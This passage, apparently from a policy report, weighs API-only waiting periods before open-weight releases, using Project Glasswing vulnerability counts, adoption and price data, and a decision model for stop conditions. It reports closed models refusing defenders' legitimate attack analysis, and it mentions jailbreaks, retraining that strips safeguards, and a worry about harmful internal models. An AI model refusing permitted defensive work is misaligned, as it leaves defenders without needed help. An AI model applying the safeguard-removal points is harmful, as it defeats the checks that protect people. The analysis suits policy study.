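Anthropic launched the largest experiment of this kind, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic expected others to build similar models before long. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated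 $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join, including providers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

The early partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports more than 10,000 rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Outsiders cannot check the overall total. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public figures leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

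Anthropic also used its models to search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. It publishes counts for this part of the work. In the table, the May figures below the first row cover only flaws that the model or a reviewer rated as serious, while the November figures cover all flaws.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
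| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security experts or Anthropic | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 (14% of those reported) | 629 (12% of those reported) |

After seven months, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. The true share is probably somewhat higher. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may not describe real flaws, and it may have missed patches that maintainers didn't announce. But even at 100 patches a month, which is faster than their average so far, maintainers would need almost four years to deal with the remaining 4,458 reports.

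Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. The project was only six weeks old, so this average probably left out most of the slow cases, which were still unpatched. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. Companies working on their own code didn't have to wait for an overworked volunteer to read a report, and they did much better. Customers of a related Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

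The security company VulnCheck is much more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. This is lower than the 629 on the dashboard partly because the ledger hides most details until a flaw's disclosure period ends. VulnCheck also takes the rise in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600 in two months, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines these duplicates as repeats of Anthropic's own findings, so they are not evidence of that.

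Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have patched them in time. The figures don't show which explanation is right, although timely patching would be a success for Glasswing.

Glasswing is only a partial precedent for releasing weights. Anthropic said at the start that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and in October it moved the members into a broader programme of restricted access for security professionals. It never faced a date after which anyone could download the model. It could add partners, extend the programme or tighten the rules as it learned, but a developer loses all these options when it publishes the weights.

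However long a developer waits, competitors limit the time defenders have. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months after Glasswing began. *GLM-5.3*, an article on the Donweb blog, reports tests in which the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. Z.ai had one in less than three months, when maintainers still had most of the open-source reports to deal with.

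### Where the comparison breaks down

A software maker can repair the specific flaw described in a bug report, but nobody can write a patch for a model's general skill at hacking. Each organisation has to search its own systems for flaws, and many organisations often depend on the same code. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) describes how complicated disclosure becomes when a flaw affects many makers at once, and expects more such cases as people use AI to examine the same basic software.

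The developer also has to decide whom to leave out. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need access to the best cyber tools, while Glasswing had about 200 members after its expansion. A patch from Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects many people who never used the model, which makes the exclusion less unfair, but it does little for a hospital that runs its own old software.

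Weaknesses in the model itself also fit the old process poorly. If a researcher finds a jailbreak for a hosted model, the provider can try to block it for all users. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, argues that even such a jailbreak is a coordination problem rather than one company's bug, because it may affect many services. It adds that for open weights, the problem extends to modified versions that the developer does not control.

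Patches also reach users late. Willis of Project Zero pointed out in 2025 that part of the delay comes before users have anything to install. After the developer of a software component finishes a patch, the companies that use the component may not yet have built the patch into their own products. A phone maker, for example, may have to adapt and test it for dozens of models. Maintainers have released the 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard, but Anthropic says it cannot tell how widely people have installed them.

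This delay matters more when a window ends with the weights becoming public. Attackers can give the downloaded model a recent patch and ask it how to attack people who have not installed it. A window in which defenders publish thousands of patches could leave users who are slow to update in more danger on release day than before, because each patch reveals a flaw that some of them still have. Defenders should still write the patches, but the window should leave time to install them.

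The reasons for publishing also differ. A researcher normally publishes a flaw because it is already in everyone's software, where attackers may find it anyway, and because publication puts pressure on the maker. Both reasons are weaker for a model. Attackers cannot use the weights until the developer releases them, so keeping them private limits what attackers can do until a competitor publishes an equally capable model. Release would also put the pressure on thousands of organisations that never agreed to a deadline.

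A waiting period has to leave open the option of not releasing the weights, and vulnerability disclosure has a few precedents for this. CERT/CC may decline to publish a report, and Project Zero made an exception to its deadline for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design that manufacturers could not fix quickly. A model that could help with many kinds of attack at once is closer to these cases than to an ordinary bug.

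But a deadline is useful mainly because it makes people act, and removing the date altogether would lose that benefit. A developer could keep most of it by announcing the earliest date it might release the weights and making clear that it may still decide not to.

### How long a head start is useful

About two months would be valuable to a well-organised company that maintains its own software. It might need two weeks to search its most exposed code and check the results, and another two to write patches. Anthropic's new policy then allows 30 days for installation. A company that updates its customers' software automatically could finish sooner. Volunteer projects would need many more months, judging by Glasswing's first seven months, and patching equipment in power stations or factories may take years.

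Z.ai's two-week window for GLM-5.3 gave its partners enough time to search for flaws and perhaps repair the worst ones, but not enough for most customers to receive the repairs. A window of three or four weeks, such as the one in which Mistral's vetted testers tried Large 4, lets the largest software makers release a first round of patches. Defenders probably make the best use of a very short window by taking steps that are faster than patching, such as switching off a vulnerable feature, disconnecting an exposed machine from the internet or writing rules to detect new kinds of attack.

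A head start stops being useful to defenders once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. This limits the value of a waiting period for many open-weight models, since AISI found that the leading ones trail closed models by months in cyber skills. Defenders with access to the best closed model may already have found most of the vulnerabilities the new one would find. The waiting period helps them more if the closed models were too expensive, were unavailable in their country or refused to reproduce an attack. It is most valuable when an open-weight model is more capable than anything else defenders can use.

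Defenders in biology have no equivalent of a software patch. British and American regulators authorised COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. That was extraordinarily fast, yet most of the world's population had to wait longer for a dose. The scientists also knew which virus they were fighting. A developer that finds its AI model unusually helpful with biological weapons may not know which weapon someone would try to make, and telling many defenders what the model can do might give an attacker ideas.

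Some biological defences can change quickly. Once somebody has identified a dangerous sequence, a company that sells synthetic DNA could start refusing orders for it within days. Vaccines, better air filtration and large stocks of protective equipment take months or years to prepare, far longer than any waiting period developers have used. Filtering the training data may be more promising, since Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge comes from particular documents, such as laboratory protocols. If filtering works, it protects people from the day of release, and nobody else has to prepare. If it does not, a few weeks of early access will not give biological defenders enough time, and the developer would have to keep the weights private for much longer or not release them at all.

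## What delay costs researchers, competitors and adopters

Keeping a model's weights private also disadvantages people who would never misuse it. Researchers cannot examine how the model works, other companies cannot sell access to it, and organisations that must keep their data in-house cannot use it. How much they lose depends mostly on how long the delay lasts and what other models they can download in the meantime.

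### Research that needs the weights

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sorts studies by the access they require. A closed model served through an API is enough to show that at least one language model can do something, or to generate solutions that a computer can then check. Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's answers by examining the calculations inside it, needs the weights. Most other work, such as measuring a model's abilities or comparing it with other models, could use closed models in principle, but today's services rarely meet the conditions for this.

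One problem for researchers is that providers change their models. Between March and June 2023, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60 per cent. OpenAI has since retired both of those versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat that part of the test. Such changes are a bigger problem during the waiting period if the developer is still training the model, as Mistral was with Large 4. A hosted service also adds hidden instructions, filters and other software to the model, and a researcher cannot tell which part produced an answer.

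Vetted access can replace the weights for some studies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes special APIs that give evaluators some white-box tools without the weights. These would suit many tests of dangerous abilities and some tests of tampering. But company staff have to spend time setting them up, and evaluators often get only a few days. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest evaluations discussed in the paper take more than 20 working days, which is longer than Mistral's whole window.

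Open-weight models are now common in research. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified 157,446 papers that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. Among the 2026 papers that relied on a single model family, 44.0 per cent used an open-weight one. Among those that used several families, 87.2 per cent included at least one open-weight family. Some researchers may not have needed the weights and may have picked a model because it was cheap or worked well in Chinese.

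Very few papers relied on the kind of enormous model that recent windows have covered. Only 19 of 16,125 papers used Moonshot's Kimi and no other model family. A laboratory that wants to know how refusals work can usually study a smaller model it already has, as Che and colleagues did when they attacked Llama-3-8B. This work also benefits users of closed models, because the developers of those models often adopt risk-reduction techniques that began on open-weight models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A delay of a few weeks therefore slows this research little, but ending the publication of weights altogether would harm it greatly, because researchers would be studying older and older models.

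A short delay does more harm to research on the newest abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Software makers need to learn about such abilities soon, and the study came out about two months after Z.ai published the weights. The researchers might have been able to use a hosted model instead, but its provider could have blocked the work.

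### Losing ground while rivals publish

Developers often release similar models within days of each other. Tunguz (2026) lists three from July 2026: Thinking Machines released Inkling on the 15th, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on the 16th and Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 on the 19th. A developer that delays releasing its weights gives people time to settle on a competitor's model.

Users can switch quickly. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) measured traffic to each month's ten most popular open-weight models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2 per cent of that traffic. Meta's share fell from 37.4 per cent to zero in the first seven months of 2025, meaning that its models had dropped out of the top ten, though they still had some users.

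Chinese developers gained most from these changes. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese open-weight language models 1.15 billion times and American ones 723 million times, although American models had led until July 2025. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. Download counts are a crude measure, because automated software may download the same small model thousands of times, while a company with a million customers may download its model once. But 70 per cent of the new modified models uploaded in February 2026 were also based on Chinese models.

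Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies publish weights irregularly, so nobody can plan around the next release. If that is right, an American company should lose fewer adopters during a waiting period with a known end date than during an equally long one without a date. The brief also cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak than American ones. A company that waits out of caution may therefore send some users to a less safe model. This argument is weaker when Chinese companies wait too, as Z.ai and Moonshot did in 2026.

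Closed models have also lost market share. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI accounted for 64 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025, 62 per cent a year later and 23 per cent in July 2026. Their traffic still grew almost fortyfold over the period because the whole market grew so fast. OpenRouter's customers can change models unusually easily, so these figures probably exaggerate how far the wider market has moved.

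### Prices, and who gains from a long window

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less to use than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Nagle and Yue, in a study described by MIT Sloan, put the difference at 87 per cent and estimate that the world could save about $25 billion a year by moving work to open models wherever that made sense. If a 23-day window delayed all of those savings, the loss would be about $1.6 billion. Delaying a single model would cost a small fraction of that, because people could still use the other open models.

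The price difference is smaller among the most capable models. Tunguz calculated in July 2026 that the median leading open-weight model was only about 15 per cent cheaper than GPT-5.2. According to Taboga, a standard set of tests cost 29 per cent less to run on Kimi K3 than on GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 was about half as fast. Price also seems to matter less to customers than one might expect. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that models priced 10 per cent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use.

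Publishing the weights lowers prices partly by letting other companies sell access to the same model. Demirer and colleagues found that more than 20 companies were serving some open models. During an API-only window, the developer can keep all of this business. It earns money from API use and subscriptions and can charge customers for fine-tuning, revenue that *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* associates with closed models. A developer with a profitable API therefore has a commercial reason to prolong the window and can describe the extra weeks as a precaution.

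The incentive to keep a model API-only can be strong even for Alibaba, which leads the world in open-weight downloads. Epoch AI lists its Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. A company short of computing power has an incentive to release weights instead, and Kyle Chan told Krywko that American chip export controls make open weights more attractive to Chinese developers for this reason.

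A month or two of exclusive API sales could also help a developer finance its next model. Hedlin notes that some open-weight developers struggle to raise money because investors doubt that a free model will be profitable. The income could also pay for better safeguards, which Casper and colleagues say private companies currently have little incentive to develop for open-weight models.

Large companies would find a compulsory window easiest to manage because they already have servers, billing systems and staff who investigate abuse. A university group that has trained a strong model might have none of these, and would have to build a service or hand the model to a company that has one. Even Moonshot ran out of capacity within days of launching K3. Small firms that build products on other people's models would have to wait for the weights or accept the developer's terms. *The 2026 Singapore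 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that keeping the weights of some models closed could concentrate a lot of power. A delay of a few weeks is unlikely to do that, but long windows for every strong model might. Exempting small developers would help, but their models could be just as dangerous as those of larger companies.

### Adopters who cannot use the API

An API is no use to a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to another company, or to a ship without reliable internet. Both can run an open-weight model on their own machines. Tse and colleagues also mention that local groups can fine-tune a model themselves to serve languages and regional needs that large developers neglect. A hosted fine-tuning service could meet some of this need during the waiting period, if the groups could afford it and were allowed to share their data.

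The number of organisations in this position is hard to estimate. Linux Foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* reports that about 63 per cent of companies actively use open models. However, the foundation promotes open-source software, and many of those companies may use models that somebody else hosts. Taboga thinks only a small, though important, part of the market has the hardware and staff to turn published weights into a working service. Özcan and colleagues point to nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects on GitHub in 2024 and growing numbers of contributors from Africa, Asia and Latin America, but they concede that few studies have measured the economic benefits of open-weight models directly.

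Customers in finance, manufacturing and health care worry most about losing access, according to Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). In June 2026, an American export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. Stock argued that nobody can cut off a model whose weights are public. Mistral benefits when customers are nervous about American suppliers, but his argument is correct for copies they have already downloaded. During Large 4's 23-day API-only window, users still depended on Mistral for access.

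Security teams have another reason to want weights, because closed models can refuse to help them analyse an attack. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of the model-hosting site Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers with closed models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This also meant that the stolen passwords and keys in the records weren't sent to an outside model provider.

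The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that defenders need some capable open-weight model, but weaker evidence against waiting periods before weights are released. GLM-5.2 was already public, so delaying the next model would have changed nothing. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model before an emergency, and says its experience is no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

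Refusals can also stem from a provider's policy and have little to do with whether the weights are available. SiliconANGLE (2026) repeats a developer's claim that Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused. The article appeared on 20 July, a week before Moonshot's date for publishing the weights, so the developer must have used K3 as a hosted service. A provider can give defenders much of this help before it releases the weights if it relaxes its filters for them, as Mistral did for its vetted testers.

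### How the cost grows with time

A model soon loses its lead over its competitors. Demirer and colleagues found in December 2025 that the leading model on OpenRouter usually kept its position for only a few months, and that none of the ten most popular models had existed ten months earlier. Moonshot replaced its best model about every 90 days, launching Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, K2.6 on 20 April, K3 on 16 July and K3.1 Pro on 23 October.

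Closed models also keep improving during the waiting period. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best score has been rising by 14 points a year. Open-weight models were already about four months behind closed models in early 2026. An open-weight model released after a further six-month delay would be about ten months behind.

Lambert and Brand's download figures allow a rough estimate of lost adoption. People downloaded Kimi K2.5 about 5.6 million times in its first 60 days and 10.4 million times in its first 90. If Moonshot had served it only through an API for the first 23 days, and downloads had then followed the same course, the day-90 total would have been the actual day-67 total, about 6.7 million, which is 36 per cent below 10.4 million. The same calculation for gpt-oss-120b gives 28 per cent.

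| Length of window | Rise in the best index score meanwhile | Share of a 90-day lead used up | Downloads lost by day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.4 points | 12% | 14–17% |
| 23 days | 0.9 points | 26% | 28–36% |
| Six months | 7 points | All of it, twice over | All |
| A year | 14 points | All of it, four times over | All |

The last column overstates the harm, because many people who would have downloaded the model can use the API instead, and most of the others will download it later. But it may understate the harm if a rival publishes a better model during the window and the developer never catches up. With a window of about 45 days, either model would lose more than half of its early downloads. For a developer that wants to win users from its competitors, a release therefore loses most of its value once the delay reaches somewhere between six weeks and three months.

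K2.5's later downloads support this estimate. In its third month, people downloaded it about 160,000 times a day. K2.6 appeared near the end of that month, and over the following four weeks the rate fell to roughly 50,000 a day. But some models stay in demand much longer. Downloads of gpt-oss-120b grew from 10.3 million after 90 days to 37.8 million by late May 2026, more than nine months after its release. DeepSeek R1 was still the most downloaded very large model 16 months after it came out.

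Released weights keep their value longest for researchers, who can still learn about refusals or tampering from a year-old model. For a hospital, the loss from waiting depends on how much better the delayed model is than the best one it can already download, and after a year there may be no difference. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year, so the hospital might be offered a model that needs a room full of processors to do work a desktop computer could do.

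### How much an API already provides

Most customers want a service rather than the weights. The service includes the model, the software around it, technical support and somebody to hold responsible when it fails. Taboga argues that publishing the weights supplies only the model. A company that wants a chatbot for its website loses little during the waiting period except the chance of a lower price.

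An API launch can put pressure on competitors too. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, as Moonshot launched K3 without yet releasing its weights, shares in the company behind Z.ai fell by 35 per cent and those of MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, by 17 per cent. This suggests that a hosted model is enough to worry its rivals, although semiconductor shares were also falling that week, and investors knew that Moonshot had promised to release the weights.

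An API delivers most of the benefit to most users, at least for a few weeks. The people it leaves out are fewer, but many have no substitute except an older open-weight model. Their losses are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the developer's sales figures.

### A warning about delaying deployment altogether

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from mid-2026, argues that delay can create risks as well as costs. Its author worries about AI companies using their best models internally to build better ones while the public has access only to older models. If the new models had harmful goals, or served only a small group of people, outsiders might find out too late to stop them. Researchers and governments would also have less time to adapt to each advance. The author tentatively advises companies not to delay public deployment unless they also slow their development and internal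 use.

The post's author accepts that holding back the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce that risk in the short term. The author also says that the biggest drawback of deploying early is plausibly that public access helps competitors speed up their own AI research.

This argument concerns deployment in general, and the post does not discuss when to publish weights. A model on a public API is already publicly deployed, so most waiting periods before a weight release would satisfy the post's author. The argument counts more against the invitation-only stage that some developers put first. The post says that limited programmes such as Project Glasswing probably miss most of the benefits of public deployment. A developer persuaded by this would open the API to everyone soon, even if it then kept the weights private for months.

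## Deciding at the end of the window

Running a window for evidence is worthwhile only if some possible result would change the decision about releasing the weights. An example with invented numbers shows how much a window can be worth while that decision is still open.

Suppose a developer sees a 10 per cent chance that its model is dangerous, meaning that people would use the published weights to do serious harm. Publishing gains 3 units if the model is safe and loses 20 if it is dangerous. The units are arbitrary, and keeping the model behind the API counts as zero. Publishing today is worth:

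0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 0.7

This is above zero, so without further evidence the developer should publish. Now suppose it first runs a window that would reveal a dangerous model with probability q and never raises a false alarm. It withholds the weights after an alarm and publishes them after silence, so it loses 20 only if the model is dangerous and the window misses this:

0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 20 = 0.7 + 2q

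The window adds 2q, so it is worth running only if 2q exceeds the loss from the delay. For rare catastrophic misuse, q might be only 0.03 in a 23-day window. The window would then add 0.06, which is 2 per cent of the gain from publishing a safe model, and three weeks of delay could easily lose more than that.

If the loss is 40, publishing today is worth −1.3, so the developer should keep the weights private unless the window provides enough reassurance. Publishing if the window passes without an alarm is worth −1.3 + 4q, which is above zero only if q exceeds about 0.33. If q is lower, the window has no value as evidence, even if the delay does no harm, because the developer should withhold the weights whether or not there is an alarm.

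The developer should publish the weights only if the chance of danger is below 3/(3 + L), where L is the loss from publishing a dangerous model. This limit is 13 per cent for a loss of 20 and 7 per cent for a loss of 40. With a starting estimate of 10 per cent and a loss of 20, the developer should publish unless an alarm during the window raises the estimate above the limit. If the loss is 40, the developer should withhold the weights unless the absence of alarms is strong enough evidence to lower the estimate below 7 per cent.

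False alarms reduce the value of a window because they stop the release of safe models. If a safe model causes an alarm with probability f, this reduction is 0.9 × 3 × f, or 2.7f. The table shows how much value a window adds before subtracting losses from delay.

| Chance of revealing a dangerous model (q) | Loss of 20, no false alarms | Loss of 20, 2% false alarms | Loss of 40, 2% false alarms |
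|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

In the first row, an alarm raises the chance of danger only from 10 to 14 per cent, barely above the 13 per cent limit. If false alarms were slightly more common, the developer should publish even after an alarm. In practice, it could investigate for a few weeks before deciding, so that a false alarm would delay the release further rather than cancel it.

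Earlier tests also affect the window's value. If tests using malicious fine-tuning have already lowered the estimated chance of danger from 10 to 4 per cent, a window adds only 0.8q when the loss is 20. Developers therefore gain most from using the window to look for dangers their laboratory tests leave out.

### What to settle before the window opens

A developer can do the calculation correctly and still reach the wrong answer for everyone else, because most of the harm falls on other people. If it expects to bear a quarter of the loss, it will count a loss of 20 as 5 and publish unless the chance of danger exceeds 37.5 per cent. It would therefore still publish after an alarm that raised the chance to 30 per cent. This is a good reason to give the decision to someone outside the product team, such as a safety officer with a veto or a board committee.

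The developer should also write its stop conditions before the window opens, because a team under pressure from customers waiting for the weights can find a harmless explanation for almost any result. A useful condition specifies a finding and the action the developer will take in response. For example, the developer might postpone publication if vetted testers get the model to break into a defended network, or if investigators confirm two cases in which the model gave help with a pathogen that no downloadable model gives.

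Such conditions are easy to meet if the search for problems is weak. The developer therefore also needs to set minimums for how many people have used the version it will publish, what share of their requests it has logged, and how many planted test accounts its monitoring team has found.

Short windows will often fail to meet that standard, so it matters a great deal what the developer does by default. In the example, a developer with thin evidence should publish the weights if the loss is 20 and withhold them if it is 40. A developer that cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth has some reason to wait, since it can still publish later. But waiting indefinitely lets it avoid the decision. It could instead extend the window by a fixed period and specify which missing evidence it will collect.

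### What Meta and others have committed to

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets unusually specific conditions for stopping deployment because of hacking risk. Meta announced this version in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. Meta first tests a model on simple exercises, each with one target and few defences, and allows ten attempts at each. If the model scores at least 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" risk and will not deploy it until it has taken harder tests. The rating becomes final if, for example, the model can break into a realistic company network without setting off standard alarms.

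Because Meta published these conditions, outsiders can apply them to other companies' models. Mistral Large 4 solved 93 per cent of Cybench, which Meta names as a source of simple exercises, so the model would very probably have needed the harder tests. Kimi K3 got through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, but nobody was defending that network, so the result does not settle whether K3 would count as high risk.

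Under its framework, Meta will release a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the risk to the lowest of three levels. For open weights, Meta assumes that attackers can retrain the model, and it promises to estimate the worst case by training the model on dangerous subjects itself. That is more than it did for Code World Model. Few safeguards survive retraining, so a high rating should nearly always prevent Meta from publishing the weights.

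Its conditions for biology are looser. One illustrative criterion requires a model above the lowest risk level to refuse or safely answer at least 80 per cent of requests in a test on biological weapons, and at least 40 per cent when testers use common attacks. A model could meet this criterion and still give harmful answers to 60 per cent of requests under attack, even before anyone retrained it.

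The person who decides at Meta is not very independent. The framework gives the decision to the Chief AI Officer or to the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under that officer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also led the development of Meta's new models. In August, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that the board would approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. This puts some distance between the review and the product team, but he did not say whether the board could block a release, and he acknowledged that Meta remains founder-controlled.

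Meta also promises to report risks seen in earlier, more limited deployments, and to update its assessment when a closed model becomes open. It has already retested a model when access widened. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* explains that the company's testing took into account that API customers could build their own agents around the model. But the framework doesn't specify a minimum closed period or how much observed misuse would stop a release.

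The history of Muse Spark 1.2 suggests that observed misuse was not central to Meta's decision. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) points out that Meta launched the model with closed weights and committed to publishing them only five days later. Fortune (2026) connected the commitment to competition from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. Meta could have reversed its plan in the remaining 66 days, but it had not announced any finding that would make it do so. In October, Meta assessed the open version under a newer document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so it may not have used the April rules.

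| Framework | Stop conditions | Who decides | If the evidence is thin | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Test results for hacking, looser criteria for biology | Two executives, with a review by the board | No release until the harder hacking tests are complete | A world without general-purpose AI |
| Tse and colleagues | Red lines for each kind of danger | The developer | No fixed rule, but the developer should report its uncertainty | Existing tools and closed models |
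| Thinking Machines | Promised for later | The company | Access should not widen | Existing open-weight models |

Thinking Machines' default is the strictest as written, because it requires evidence for every step towards openness, but the company has not yet specified how much evidence.

### When a rival publishes first

A rival's release can make a window much less useful before it ends. Suppose another company publishes an equally capable model in the second week. Anyone who wants to do harm can use that model, so withholding a similar one prevents very little. In the example, the loss might fall from 20 to 2, and the gain from 3 to 1 because users already have a free alternative. Publishing is still worth 0.7, but a window now adds only 0.2q, a tenth of what it added before.

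The argument that releasing a model's weights would add little risk works only if an equally dangerous open-weight model is already available, and general benchmark scores don't establish that. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking but outperformed GLM-5.2. A developer with a model at GLM-5.2's level could reasonably have argued that releasing it would add little risk. Moonshot could not argue this for K3, because it outperformed every other open-weight model on these tests.

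A rival's announcement that it will release a model is also a weaker reason to publish than an actual release, because the rival may change its mind. If two companies each cite the other's plans, both may publish models that neither would have published alone.

When several developers have similar models, one company's caution protects people only if the others are cautious too. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of discovering the danger during its window. If they keep their results secret, the chance that all five discover it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. If they share their results, one discovery is enough to warn all five, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent.

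Sharing alarms could therefore help much more than lengthening any single window, but the other four companies would have to believe the alarm and give up a release because of it. They would also share each other's false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is 2 per cent for each company, the chance of at least one false alarm among five safe models is almost 10 per cent.

Zuckerberg thinks the right length of a delay depends on how far ahead a country's developers are. In Meta's essay, he argues that delaying American releases by even a month could end the country's lead, but accepts that developers who are more than a few months ahead could use some of that time to reduce new risks. This is reasonable as far as competition goes, but a company's lead does not measure how dangerous its model is, and a company that has fallen behind may have built a model that is just as harmful.

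Hedlin argues that the United States would make the world less safe by leaving open-weight models to China, because people would download more dangerous Chinese models instead. A safer American model would protect users who choose it, but a criminal could still choose the Chinese one. Hedlin also argues, more usefully for closed windows, that the two countries could more easily agree on common safety standards if both had leading open-weight models, because each would be giving up something comparable. A shared waiting period would also put each developer at less of a disadvantage, since its rivals would be waiting too.

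### A baseline that rises in small steps

Thinking Machines compared Inkling with models that people could already download. The next developer can include Inkling in its comparison, and the developer after that can include the next developer's model, so small increases in risk can compound.

Suppose developers regard a rise of up to three points on a biology test as immaterial, and a new leading open-weight model appears every month. The best score among open-weight models could then rise by 36 points in a year, even though each developer found that its own release made no material difference. This is more likely if the test has a wide margin of error, because a developer may be unable to tell a three-point rise from chance.

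Tse and colleagues want intensive tests and outside audits for an open-weight model that is more capable than any closed one, and lighter checks for one well below the best closed models. This saves effort, but under this rule an open-weight model with the same dangerous skills needs less scrutiny as closed models improve. They partly correct for this by asking developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change their thresholds.

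There is still a good case for marginal-risk tests. A company controls only the difference its own release makes. Withholding a model that is no more dangerous than ten others deprives researchers and businesses of something useful while barely hindering criminals. A stricter rule would also burden the companies that obey it and leave more of the market to those that don't. Thinking Machines adds that defenders already have to deal with existing models, so another of similar strength doesn't give them a new problem. Defences also improve, so a fixed limit on capability could block models that society can handle by then.

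These arguments justify a single release better than a long series of releases. Each release changes the baseline for every later developer, and a comparison made on one day omits this effect. Gains in capability are also easier to measure than improvements in defences, so a developer can too easily assume that defences have kept pace.

A fixed limit would stop the baseline from gradually rising. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an international agreement not to publish the weights of models above certain capability thresholds, such as the ability of an expert virologist. Wang now runs Meta's AI work. Meta's framework does not adopt this limit, but it also uses a fixed comparison, to what people could do without general-purpose AI. A rival's release therefore does not allow Meta to release a more dangerous model. The disadvantage is that Meta could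 withhold a model when equally dangerous ones were already public.

The virologist standard is also hard to apply. OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss scored above human experts on some biology tests and below them on others. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperformed experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and solving laboratory problems. Depending on the test, the best closed models may already exceed the limit that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to set for open ones.

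A developer could limit the creep without a fixed ban by comparing its model with both today's best open-weight model and the best one available on a fixed date, such as the start of the year. If the second comparison showed a large rise, the developer could still publish the weights, but it would have to explain why the total rise was acceptable.

### The lag behind closed models

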